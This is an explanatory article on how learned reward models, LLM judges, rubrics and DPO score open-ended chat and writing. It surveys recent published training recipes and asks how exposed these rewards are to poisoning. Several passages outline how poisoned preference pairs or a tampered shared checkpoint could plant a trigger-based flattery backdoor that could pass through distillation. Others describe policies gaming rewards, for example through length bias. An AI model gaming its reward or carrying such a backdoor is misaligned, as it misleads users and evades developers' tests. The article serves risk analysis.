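# Learned reward models for chat quality, safety and writing, and their exposure to poisoning

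## How a response without a checkable answer gets a reward

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's output, so that further training can steer the language model towards output that scores well. Developers used reward models to turn raw text predictors into chat assistants, teaching them how to talk, what to refuse and how to write. Training for mathematics and programming has since largely moved to rewards from programs that check the answer, but no program can check whether a reply is kind or a story is good.

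A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make it useful and safe. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly published recipe for post-training, describes several stages. In the early stages the model imitates good answers, and in the last it learns by reinforcement, which needs a way to score whatever the model produces but no example answers to copy.

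### The training loop

The model in training, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt, and each response gets a score. Training then updates the model's weights to make the higher-scored responses more likely and the lower-scored ones less likely, before moving to the next prompt. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, the policy writes 16 responses per question, and the training code subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the average is 1, so training makes the first response more likely and the last less likely, and does not push the middle two in either direction.

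For some prompts, simple code can score the response. *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, uses the example of adding up all the prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code extract the final number from the response and give a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. If the task is to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the code runs the function on inputs with known outputs (a unit test) and gives a reward if the results are right.

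Responses to three other prompts are harder to check. One user writes late at night that a lump in their neck has not gone away in two weeks, and asks whether to worry. Another, who may be a locked-out tenant or a burglar, asks how to pick a common door lock. A third wants a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. A program could confirm that the story mentions a seal and stays under 500 words, but it could not distinguish a charming story from a dull one, or a calm reply to the first user from a cold one. Nor could it judge the reply about the lock, since either a refusal or a full answer might be a mistake.

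Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made up the bear example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to illustrate what OpenAI's customers were asking for. Requests like it, for open-ended generation or brainstorming, made up about 57% of the prompts in their dataset. Classification and question answering, the tasks that are easiest to mark automatically, made up about 18%.

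### The scalar reward model

People find it hard to score a story but much easier to say which of two stories they like better, so the standard method uses preference data. This consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for which is better. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give an example in which a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests an apology, a reason and a new deadline, while the rejected one advises saying "you were busy" and leaving the professor to deal with it.

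A scalar reward model turns many such pairs into a scoring function. The developer takes a language model and adds a small linear layer on top, which converts the network's internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number. No explanation comes with it. To train the network, the developer needs a rule that connects two scores to one human choice, and the usual rule is one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores rA and rB, then

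P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose the model gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1. The difference is 2, so the predicted probability that a person would choose A is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, which is about 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if they chose B. If they chose B, the update moves the two scores closer together, and B's score can end up above A's if people made the same choice in enough similar pairs.

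Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that adding a constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so only the differences between scores carry meaning. Scores of 103 and 101, for example, would have given the same 0.88. A score of −14.5, a figure from *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is informative only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. This does no harm in the training loop, because adding 100 to all four scores in the earlier example also raises their average by 100 and leaves the update unchanged.

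Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against a reward learned from preferences, though the preference labels may also come from another language model. The reward usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to its training data.

Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses per prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. The labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had trained them 72% of the time, and those of labellers they had never seen 70% of the time. The models therefore agreed with people roughly as often as people agreed with each other, which is respectable, but the rankings contain a good deal of noise or honest disagreement.

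Some disagreements between people cannot be represented by a single score per answer. Zeng and colleagues construct a case in which three people rank three answers. From best to worst, the first person ranks them 3, 1, 2; the second ranks them 2, 3, 1; and the third ranks them 1, 2, 3. Each person is consistent, but when their votes are pooled, answer 1 beats answer 2, answer 2 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 1, each by two to one. No assignment of one number per answer can reproduce this cycle.

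### From RLHF to verifiable rewards

The method predates chatbots. Christiano and colleagues introduced its modern form in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), for simulated robots and Atari games. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Others then applied the method to summarising text. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied it to instructions of every sort, and labellers preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT followed later that year. In 2024 Lambert and colleagues gave the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to training against a checking program, and OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek-R1 showed how much it could improve a model's mathematics and code. Lambert writes that reasoning models still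 use large amounts of RLHF as well.

### Other sources of reward

A verifiable reward keeps the training loop but replaces the reward model with a function. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert and colleagues used a function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and zero otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts covered school mathematics, competition mathematics, and instructions with a checkable constraint. When they added a reward model's score, the results were noisier than with the check alone. Checkers also make mistakes, mostly by rejecting good answers. Wang and colleagues describe a program that expects "3 hours" and marks "180 minutes" wrong. The larger limit is that the method only works for tasks where someone can write a check.

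An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare responses, without being trained for that job. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) established the practice for evaluating chatbots. Its prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and creativity, ignore the responses' length and order, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. Strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed among themselves. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes that a judge that compares pairs does not give each response its own score, which the training loop needs as a reward. A developer can instead ask the judge to mark each response out of ten.

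Like an LLM judge, a generative reward model writes out a judgment from which the training code reads the reward, but it has been trained specifically to judge. (Many writers, including Lambert, use the two names interchangeably.) *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes one way to train such a model. Several frontier models grade each sample response against a list of criteria, and the median grade on each criterion becomes the target. A smaller model is then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for well-formed output and for matching the targets. Its written reasoning is not graded. This gives the smaller model a checkable reward during its own training, even though it is learning to grade responses that have no checkable answer. It also inherits any errors the frontier models share.

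A rubric is a written list of criteria against which a judge scores a response, replacing one vague question with several narrower ones. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model drafts the list for each prompt and sorts the criteria into essential, important, optional and "pitfall" (common mistakes). In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), the judge marks each criterion 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. For the user with the lump, a rubric might give weight 5 to saying when to see a doctor, 3 to naming the common harmless causes, and 2 to avoiding alarming language. A reply that does the first and last but skips the causes scores 7 out of 10. The marks show which criterion the reply missed, which a bare −14.5 does not. But someone still has to choose the criteria and weights, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the method as strongly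 dependent on the quality of the judge.

All four methods give the training loop a single number. "Scalar reward model" therefore refers to the kind of network that produces the number, and a training run can use scalar rewards without that network.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the loop as well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the goal that RLHF pursues, high reward less a penalty for drift, and worked out what the ideal policy would look like. The solution can be turned around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

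reward = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is impractical to compute, but it cancels because the Bradley–Terry rule uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. This leaves a penalty on the policy's own probabilities, so a developer can train directly on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Zeng and colleagues argue that DPO can go wrong where the pairs cover too few kinds of answer, because it learns only from those pairs and never from fresh responses by the policy. DPO also depends on preference data as completely as RLHF does.

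### How a reward goes wrong

Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues note that reward models tend to overrate long answers and answers that match the user's existing beliefs. A policy that tries thousands of variations will find such weaknesses even if nobody intends it to. In its final stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

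Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data, or of a model that others will train with. For example, an attacker could contribute pairs to a public preference dataset and, wherever the prompt mentions a certain company, label the more flattering response as better. A reward model trained on those pairs will tend to score flattery of that company highly, and the policy may learn to flatter it from those scores without ever seeing the corrupted data. This would be a backdoor, which is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, in this case the company's name. Ordinary tests could easily miss it because few would include the trigger.

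An attacker could also target the reward model itself. Developers publish reward models alongside their chat models as checkpoints, which are saved model weights that others can download and use. The *Tülu 3* release lists one reward-model checkpoint, with 8 billion parameters, for final models of three sizes, the largest with 405 billion. That checkpoint provided the starting weights for an auxiliary network that estimates expected reward during training, but it did not supply the reward itself. One small checkpoint can therefore influence several much larger models, sometimes indirectly.

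This leaves open why developers would still train a policy against a scalar reward model in late 2026, when judges, rubrics and DPO are available and the scalar model outputs scores without explanations. It also leaves open whether the continued use of scalar models concentrates the risk of poisoning. If many developers download the same few reward-model checkpoints, a single corrupted file could affect all of them. If they train their own, or have stopped using scalar models, an attacker would have to target the preference data, the judge or the rubric instead.

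## What published training recipes use for chat, safety and writing

Developers who release a model's weights often publish a technical report on its training. Some of these reports identify the reward used to train chat behaviour, but many are vague. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) complain in *Rufus-Air* that developers tend to leave out the details another team would need. The more detailed reports of the past year show no standard approach. A team at Amazon downloaded a public scalar reward model, NVIDIA trained its own and switched to a generative reward model three months later, and DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models.

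### Rufus-Air: reusing a public reward model

Rufus-Air, which Chang and colleagues built at Amazon and described in September 2026, is the clearest recent case of a developer training a model with someone else's scalar reward model. They trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages. The first stage trained it to imitate about nine million example responses from public datasets. The next six used reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following, general tool use, coding agents and web search. LLM judges scored instruction following and web search, and programs computed the reward in the other four. Only the eighth stage, which the team calls RLHF, used a learned scalar reward.

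The team added that stage because the model's answers had grown longer during the earlier training without becoming more useful, and because nothing in that training had checked the final answers for harmful or incoherent content. To reward open-ended answers, the team chose Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public 8-billion-parameter checkpoint. An open reward model would let others reproduce the recipe and would require no new human labels. The team preferred reinforcement learning to DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own responses rather than a fixed set of pairs.

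The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with human preference labels that Anthropic released in 2022. The team discarded examples with missing, empty or degenerate responses, which left 75,815 of the original 112,052, and used only the prompts from those. The policy wrote new responses and the Skywork model scored them, so flipping the human labels in the team's copy of HH-RLHF would not have affected the training. An attacker who tampered with the Skywork checkpoint, however, could have influenced the reward for any response.

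Chang and colleagues also report that three kinds of prompts worked poorly. Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts made the model noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding and instruction following. The reward model had difficulty giving consistent scores on prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied public dataset from NVIDIA, and the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following declined. Prompts about instruction following and tool use were also unsuitable, because the reward model could not reliably tell whether a response met a complicated set of constraints.

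The HelpSteer3 failure is surprising because the Skywork model had separated that dataset's existing pairs well beforehand. It scored the preferred response 6.7 points above the rejected one on average, compared with 4.2 points on HH-RLHF. A reward model can evidently distinguish preferred from rejected responses in a fixed dataset and still guide training poorly, since the policy generates new responses and keeps changing.

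The team ran RLHF last because it expected the policy to exploit a learned reward if given enough time. The order of the stages follows how easily the policy could game each reward, so that the most exploitable one shapes the model for the shortest time. Instruction following came early, even though an LLM judge scored it, because the model could already do most of what the judge rewarded and the team saw no serious reward hacking there. RLHF could still degrade what the model had learned earlier, since every stage updates the same weights, but the damage was small. Scores on the other benchmarks that the team monitored during the stage moved by no more than 1.3 points. The largest change was a drop from 85.0 to 83.75 on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

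Chang and colleagues describe the scores of Bradley–Terry reward models as unbounded and noisy, and warn that a higher score does not always mean a better response. To discourage padding, they reduced the scores of overlong responses, but only when the raw score was positive. This rule depends on where zero falls, which is arbitrary because only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score would leave those differences unchanged but expose more of the long responses to the penalty.

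The team released the model as it stood after 29 iterations of this stage. They measured the effect with Arena-Hard v2, in which an LLM judge (here Claude Sonnet 4) compares a model's responses to difficult open-ended prompts with those of an early version of GPT-4. The win rate rose from 83.06% to 89.05% on hard prompts and from 38.56% to 52.97% on creative writing.

The gain in creative writing is large for such a short stage, but the final score is still below the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, the chat model that GLM's developer made from the same base. Creative writing is the only benchmark in the team's comparison where Rufus-Air trails that model. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only judge, so the result shows that the policy moved towards writing that Claude Sonnet 4 rates highly, which readers may or may not prefer. Harmful content was one of the two reasons for the stage, but the team's benchmarks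 include no safety test, so the effect on it is unknown.

### Nemotron-Cascade: a scalar model built in-house

Nine months earlier, in December 2025, NVIDIA published a recipe that relied much more heavily on a scalar reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, starting from Alibaba's public Qwen3 base models. RLHF was the first stage of reinforcement learning and ran for about 800 steps.

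The reward model had 72 billion parameters, nine times as many as the smaller of the two policies. It started from another public Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and was trained on 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 of these came from HelpSteer3 and its predecessor HelpSteer2, which contain human judgments of responses.

The team used language models to generate additional, difficult pairs. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote a prompt so that it strayed slightly off topic, and a newer, stronger version of DeepSeek-V3 answered the rewritten prompt. The team paired this fluent answer to the wrong question, as the worse response, with a good answer from the older version. If the weaker model had written the bad answers, the reward model could have spotted them too easily. The team also tried asking strong models directly for subtly wrong answers, but this didn't work.

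The team trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Accuracy rose from about 92% for the smallest model to about 95% for the largest, and the smaller models tended to score responses more on style than on overall quality. Reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but the one with the highest score did not necessarily produce the best policy.

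Even the large reward model worked reliably only on prompts like those in its training data. Other prompts often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse, so the team drew the RLHF prompts from the reward model's preference data. The team also excluded mathematics and competitive programming prompts, because programs that check answers give a more reliable reward for them. In an early run that kept the mathematics prompts, the policy's score on AIME 2025 fell by 2%. Chang and colleagues found a similar limit in their reward model, which failed on prompts with complicated constraints.

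For the 8-billion-parameter model that always reasons before answering, RLHF raised the score on ArenaHard, the predecessor of Arena-Hard v2, from 71.7 to 89.9. It also lowered the score on IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, from 66.3 to 45.5.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss. The RLHF prompts resembled those in IFEval, and the reward model gave higher scores for qualities that people like, even when these conflicted with strict instructions. For example, if a user asked for no more than 300 words, a 320-word summary might still score higher than a 290-word one because it read better.

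The next stage of training rewarded the model for meeting such constraints and more than reversed the decline. The 14-billion-parameter model's IFEval score fell from 69.8 to 56.2 during RLHF but was 81.9 in the finished model. However, a reward that checked only constraints could give full marks to a badly written summary for staying under 300 words, and in early experiments the quality of chat responses declined. The finished 14-billion-parameter model scored 89.5 on ArenaHard, down from 93.1 straight after RLHF.

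The same RLHF stage also improved programming, although its prompts included no programming problems. On LiveCodeBench v5, a collection of contest problems, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 59.6 to 70.3. The team attributes such gains to shorter and less repetitive reasoning, which helps the model finish a problem within its length limit. This gives developers a reason beyond chat to train on preferences, but not a strong reason to use a scalar reward model in particular, because another way of discouraging repetition might have worked as well.

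### NVIDIA's switch to generative reward models

The successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026), replaced the scalar model with a generative reward model, made by further training Alibaba's public reasoning model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 as a judge. Given a conversation and two candidate responses, it generates reasoning about the strengths and weaknesses of each, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. The team took this approach and most of the training recipe from Nemotron 3 Nano, a small model in NVIDIA's main Nemotron series. The prompts included a set written for safety, so the same reward model covered both chat and harmlessness.

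Producing a reward this way takes much more computation. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model compared every pair, writing out its reasoning for each of the 120 comparisons. A scalar model would have needed only 16 scores and no reasoning.

Yang and colleagues report that RLHF with the generative reward model had a negligible effect on instruction-following scores. They could therefore train instruction following first and use RLHF afterwards to recover chat quality, reversing the order in the original Nemotron-Cascade. The generative reward model may not be why they avoided the earlier loss of 20.8 points, because any of several other changes could have protected instruction following. The new RLHF stage lasted about 30 steps instead of 800, and it penalised drift from the starting model, which the old one had not done. The policy and the prompts were different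 too. The team also says that RLHF can partly trade off against instruction following, and gives this as one reason for adding a distillation stage.

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Yang and colleagues made one teacher by training a copy of their model with RLHF. The student then wrote its own responses, and training made each word more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely otherwise. The student's score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2 rose from 40.6 to 71.0 in 52 steps. Direct RLHF from the same starting point took 160 steps to reach 71.2.

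In this distillation stage, the student picks up the preferences that the reward model trained into its teacher, even though the student never receives a score from the reward model. A backdoor in the reward model could in principle pass to the student in the same way.

NVIDIA has kept preference training separate in its larger models. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), RLHF follows reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks and on software engineering, and is meant to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained an "alignment teacher" for the Super model, primarily through RLHF, and then distilled it into the final model along with teachers for other skills. The alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second.

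The reward for that teacher came from a new version of the generative reward model used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest model in the series. NVIDIA penalised the new version for long reasoning, which reduced the compute needed to run it. For the 3.5 teacher, it compared each of the policy's responses with a fixed response from Gemma 4 31B-it, a public Google model, whereas the earlier version had compared Ultra's responses with one another. The reward was the average score across several rubric criteria instead of the single overall score used before.

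In NVIDIA's tests, the finished Nemotron 3.5 Super did better against the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra when an AI model judged the responses than when people did. On the company's internal chat benchmark, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, Super won 52.7% of its comparisons and Ultra won 34.3%. On Text Arena, where people vote between models' responses, the preliminary ratings were almost level after an adjustment for style, at 1420 ± 12 for Super and 1426 ± 7 for Ultra. With an adjustment for factuality, Super led by 55 points.

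### DeepSeek-V4 and other alternatives

DeepSeek has made the most explicit break from scalar reward models. Its R1 model still used preference-based rewards in the final steps of training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company no longer uses scalar reward models for hard-to-verify tasks, which traditionally required them along with extensive human labelling. DeepSeek now writes rubrics for these tasks and has a generative reward model evaluate the responses.

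That generative reward model is the policy itself, so the same network writes and judges the responses, and reinforcement learning improves both abilities together. DeepSeek argues that the model can apply its own reasoning when it judges, which makes the scores robust, and that a small but diverse set of human annotations is enough. The company gives no measurements to support these claims or to show that the design beats a scalar model.

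If the network overrates confident or flattering answers when it judges its own output, it will reward itself for producing them, with no independent model to check its scores. Human annotations should limit this, but how much depends on what they cover. The design also removes the separate reward-model file that an attacker could replace, so the attacker would have to corrupt the policy's own training data, the rubrics or the annotations.

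DeepSeek trains separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then distills more than ten of them into a single student model. As at NVIDIA, the released model learns many of its preferences from teacher models.

*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the online retailer Shopee's report on its CompassMax-V3-Thinking model, gives a more technical reason for abandoning scalar models. When a response scores close to its group's average, a small error in its score can reverse the direction of the update. In the earlier example of four responses with scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1, training should leave the middle two alone. If the reward model mistakenly gives one of them 1.4, the average becomes 1.1, and training encourages that response and discourages the other, which is equally good.

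Shopee blames the nonlinear scores that Bradley–Terry training often produces. It instead uses a generative reward model that reasons about each response and classifies it as better than, similar to or worse than a reference answer, so two responses of nearly equal quality usually get the same reward. Shopee also found this model more accurate than the conventional reward models it tried. But with such coarse categories, every response to a prompt can fall into the same class, in which case the rewards are identical and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Much of Shopee's report is about avoiding this waste.

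Step 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model from the Chinese company StepFun, also learns from comparisons with a fixed reference response. It uses a generative reward model, not a scalar one, to reason about the two responses and estimate how likely the policy's response is to win. The training code converts that estimate into a win rate using the 1952 Bradley–Terry formula, and the win rate is the reward. Training lowers the estimate for long responses and gives no reward to responses with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language.

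*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, combines rule-based rewards, outcome reward models and generative reward models in general training that aims at correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on specific tasks. Rules are precise but cover only what a programmer can specify, while generative models are harder to exploit but give more variable scores. Z.ai mixes them to offset these weaknesses and adds high-quality responses by human writers to guide the model's style. "Outcome reward model" usually means a network that gives a finished response a single score, so GLM-5 probably still uses scalar models for part of its training, although the term alone is not proof.

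### Who still uses scalar reward models

The table lists the rewards that each developer describes for open-ended prompts. A dash marks an unknown.

| Model | Date | Reward for open-ended prompts | Maker of the reward model | Public components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade | December 2025 | Scalar reward model, 72 billion parameters | NVIDIA | Starting model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and over half of the preference pairs |
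| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | Generative reward model comparing pairs | NVIDIA | Starting model (Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507) |
| CompassMax-V3-Thinking | 2025 | Generative reward model with three classes | Shopee | – |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models | Z.ai | – |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | March 2026 | Generative reward model comparing pairs | NVIDIA | Same starting model as for Nemotron 3 Nano |
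| Step 3.5 Flash | 2026 | Generative reward model comparing with a fixed reference | StepFun | – |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | The policy itself, judging with rubrics | DeepSeek | The final models |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 2026 | Generative reward model scoring several criteria | NVIDIA | Source of the comparison response (Gemma 4 31B-it) |
| Rufus-Air | September 2026 | Scalar reward model, 8 billion parameters | Skywork | The whole reward model |

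Among the 2026 recipes, only Rufus-Air certainly uses a scalar reward model, and GLM-5 probably does. Developers that build their own reward models have mostly switched to generative ones. The clearest remaining use of scalar models is by teams that want to avoid building a reward model or collecting labels. Amazon could have afforded to do both, but Chang and colleagues wanted a recipe that teams outside the leading laboratories could repeat with public parts. This one well-documented case suggests that university groups and small companies, which have the same incentive and less money, are the most likely users of downloaded scalar models.

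Even in Rufus-Air, the scalar reward model has a much smaller role than it had in Nemotron-Cascade. It supplies the reward in one of eight stages, on simple conversational prompts, after the model being trained has learned nearly everything else. A corrupted reward model checkpoint could still do harm, because this stage is meant to make the answers harmless.

Only one of the nine recipes in the table clearly downloads a public scalar reward model, which gives little support to the idea that post-training in general now depends on a few such checkpoints. Public components are common elsewhere, however. Three NVIDIA recipes build their reward models on Alibaba's Qwen models, and the Skywork checkpoint, judging by its name, is a Qwen3 model too. A developer that stops using scalar reward models may still depend on a downloaded model to judge its policy's outputs.

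### What the recipes cannot show

Training recipes describe what a developer did but rarely compare it with alternatives. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) points out that most published recipes train on a mixture of datasets, so they show the effect of the mixture and not of any one dataset. Its own experiments instead train a separate set of added weights on each dataset and compare each result with the same base model. The five datasets cover software engineering, complex constraints, tool use, charts and business documents, but none covers open-ended chat or creative writing.

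The same difficulty affects comparisons between rewards, such as the one between the two versions of Nemotron-Cascade. Chang and colleagues measured their model before and after RLHF, which shows that the stage helped on Arena-Hard v2. They did not run the same stage with a generative reward model, so their results don't show whether one would have worked better. They also acknowledge that some of their conclusions come from training experience rather than full experiments.

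A recipe also doesn't capture everything that shaped a model's preferences. The example responses in Rufus-Air's first stage came from 17 public datasets, several of which contain text by other language models, including DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards on R1, so Rufus-Air may have absorbed some of those preferences by imitation before the Skywork model scored any of its responses. A developer could truthfully report that it used no scalar reward model even if it trained on text from models that were trained with one.

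The sample is also small, with nine recipes from six developers. The balance could change with the addition of other widely used open model families, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, Ai2's OLMo, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models.

The largest gap in the published recipes is for closed laboratories. OpenAI described its reward model in detail in 2022 (Ouyang et al.), but for current models, closed laboratories publish system cards, which mostly cover test results and risks. NVIDIA's and DeepSeek's choices are weak evidence of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do now, because those three companies have far more data from their own users and can train reward models that no outsider sees.

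## Arguments from theory and cost for keeping a scalar score

The usual defence of scalar reward models starts from the fact that no program can mark open-ended tasks. Two more technical arguments are that reinforcement learning needs scores that separate similar responses, and that a scalar model produces them with little compute. All three arguments have some force, but they support different conclusions.

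### Tasks without a checker

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) write in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* that when a task's criteria are subjective, as with creativity, the reward has to come from a learned preference model, human feedback or a language model's annotations. For example, thousands of different bedtime stories would be acceptable, but some are better than others by degrees. A pass mark would hide those differences, and competent readers will disagree about which stories are better.

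The Bradley–Terry formula allows for degrees of preference and, up to a point, for disagreement. Zeng and colleagues derive it by assuming that a person perceives each response's true reward plus a random error from a particular distribution. If two scores differ by 1.0, the formula predicts that people will choose the higher-scored response about 73% of the time. If they differ by 0.1, it predicts about 52%.

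Even questions with known answers can need this sort of grading. When Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air to search the web, a language model compared each final answer with the correct one and gave partial credit for incomplete lists. Grading the same answer again did not always give the same result.

A related argument is that a weak evaluator can usefully train a stronger policy when answers are easier to check than to produce. Solving a sudoku might take an hour, while checking the finished grid takes a minute. Stories have some of this asymmetry, since a reader who could never write a good story can still pick the better of two.

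The gap in difficulty between writing a reply and checking it is smaller for many other requests. To check a reply about a lump in the neck, a grader has to know which causes are common and when to see a doctor, which is most of what they would need to write the reply. Checking a long historical essay could take longer than writing it, because someone has to look up every claim.

A scalar model is poorly suited to checks that require intermediate steps, because it outputs a score without writing them out. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter generative reward model to write a critique of a response and then a score from 0 to 10. When they trained it to write only the score, its average accuracy on two reward-model benchmarks fell from 74.0% to 71.6%. This modest difference favours models that write a critique before scoring.

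Without a program to check the responses, a person or a model has to judge them. That is no reason to prefer a model that judges without explanation, and Mittal and colleagues include annotations by a language model in their list of options.

### Scores that differ within a group

DeepSeek-R1's training method, which adjusts each score by its group's average and spread, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The adjusted score is the response's "advantage":

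advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the earlier group with scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1, the standard deviation is about 1.63, so the advantages are +1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. (This uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by one less than the number of responses.)

If all four responses get the same score, whether 0, 1 or 9, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Training code adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) works through the case where every response is correct.

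Such groups can be common. Before the search stage, Chang and colleagues had their model attempt each candidate question eight times. It failed every time on 15.5% of the questions and succeeded every time on 31.4%. The model would have learned nothing from these questions, nearly half the total, so the team removed them.

A scalar reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, because its output is a continuous number. Ties are more common when a model writes its score as text. The 32-billion-parameter version of Song and colleagues' model gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of benchmark pairs. Eight responses would all tie much less often than two, although a policy's responses to one prompt may resemble each other more than benchmark pairs do.

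Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, describe a similar problem in training models to write long research reports. The policy may first learn to satisfy the easy or stylistic criteria in a rubric. Once every response earns full marks on those criteria, they no longer help separate good reports from mediocre ones.

However, developers can get fine-grained scores from judges as well as from scalar models. Song and colleagues averaged eight scores per response, which reduced ties to 0.47% but required eight times as many judgments. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that takes less compute. The judge chooses a whole number from 0 to 9, and the training code averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. For example, if a judge puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8, the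 reward is 7.4.

They also have a drawback, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the winner's lead. Suppose that 15 responses in a group of 16 score 0 and one scores 1. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the winner's advantage is (1 − 0.0625) / 0.25, or +3.75. If the winner scores only 0.1, the mean and the standard deviation both shrink tenfold and the advantage is still +3.75.

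Chang and colleagues give these figures for their search stage, where an LLM judge supplied the reward, but the algebra holds for any continuous reward. With Bradley–Terry scores, a lead of 0.1 means the higher-scoring response is preferred only slightly more than half the time. Training would still encourage that response as strongly as one with a lead of 1.0. If the lead came from an error in the reward model, training would amplify the error.

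Rewards of 0 or 1 limit this effect. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes that in groups of up to 16 with both passes and failures, the standard deviation is at least 0.24, which caps how much dividing by it can enlarge an update. Continuous rewards have no such minimum. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in a GRPO update that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the bound if nothing else changes.

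*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a worst case from recommendation software, where the reward was the share of people who had named a recommended item. If one response in a group included an item named by one person out of 40, and the others matched nobody's choice, that response could earn the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One training run became unstable after about 850 steps, but another model trained normally once the method also controlled the length of its lists. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* also found little harm in simulated control tasks, where dividing by the standard deviation changed the average score by no more than 0.003 in all but one setting.

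Developers also don't have to divide by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three common training methods that treat the standard deviation differently, one of which, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. Chang and colleagues also omitted it in their search stage. In a paired test, the run without the division scored between 55.8 and 64.8 on held-out questions during training, while the run with it scored between 49.7 and 58.7.

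Without the division, a lead of 1.0 in the group of 16 gives an advantage of 0.94, and a lead of 0.1 gives 0.094. But the size of the updates then depends on the scale of the scores. If a reward model's scores vary ten times as widely on poems as on emails, the poems will produce updates about ten times as large, whether or not the differences between the poems matter more to readers.

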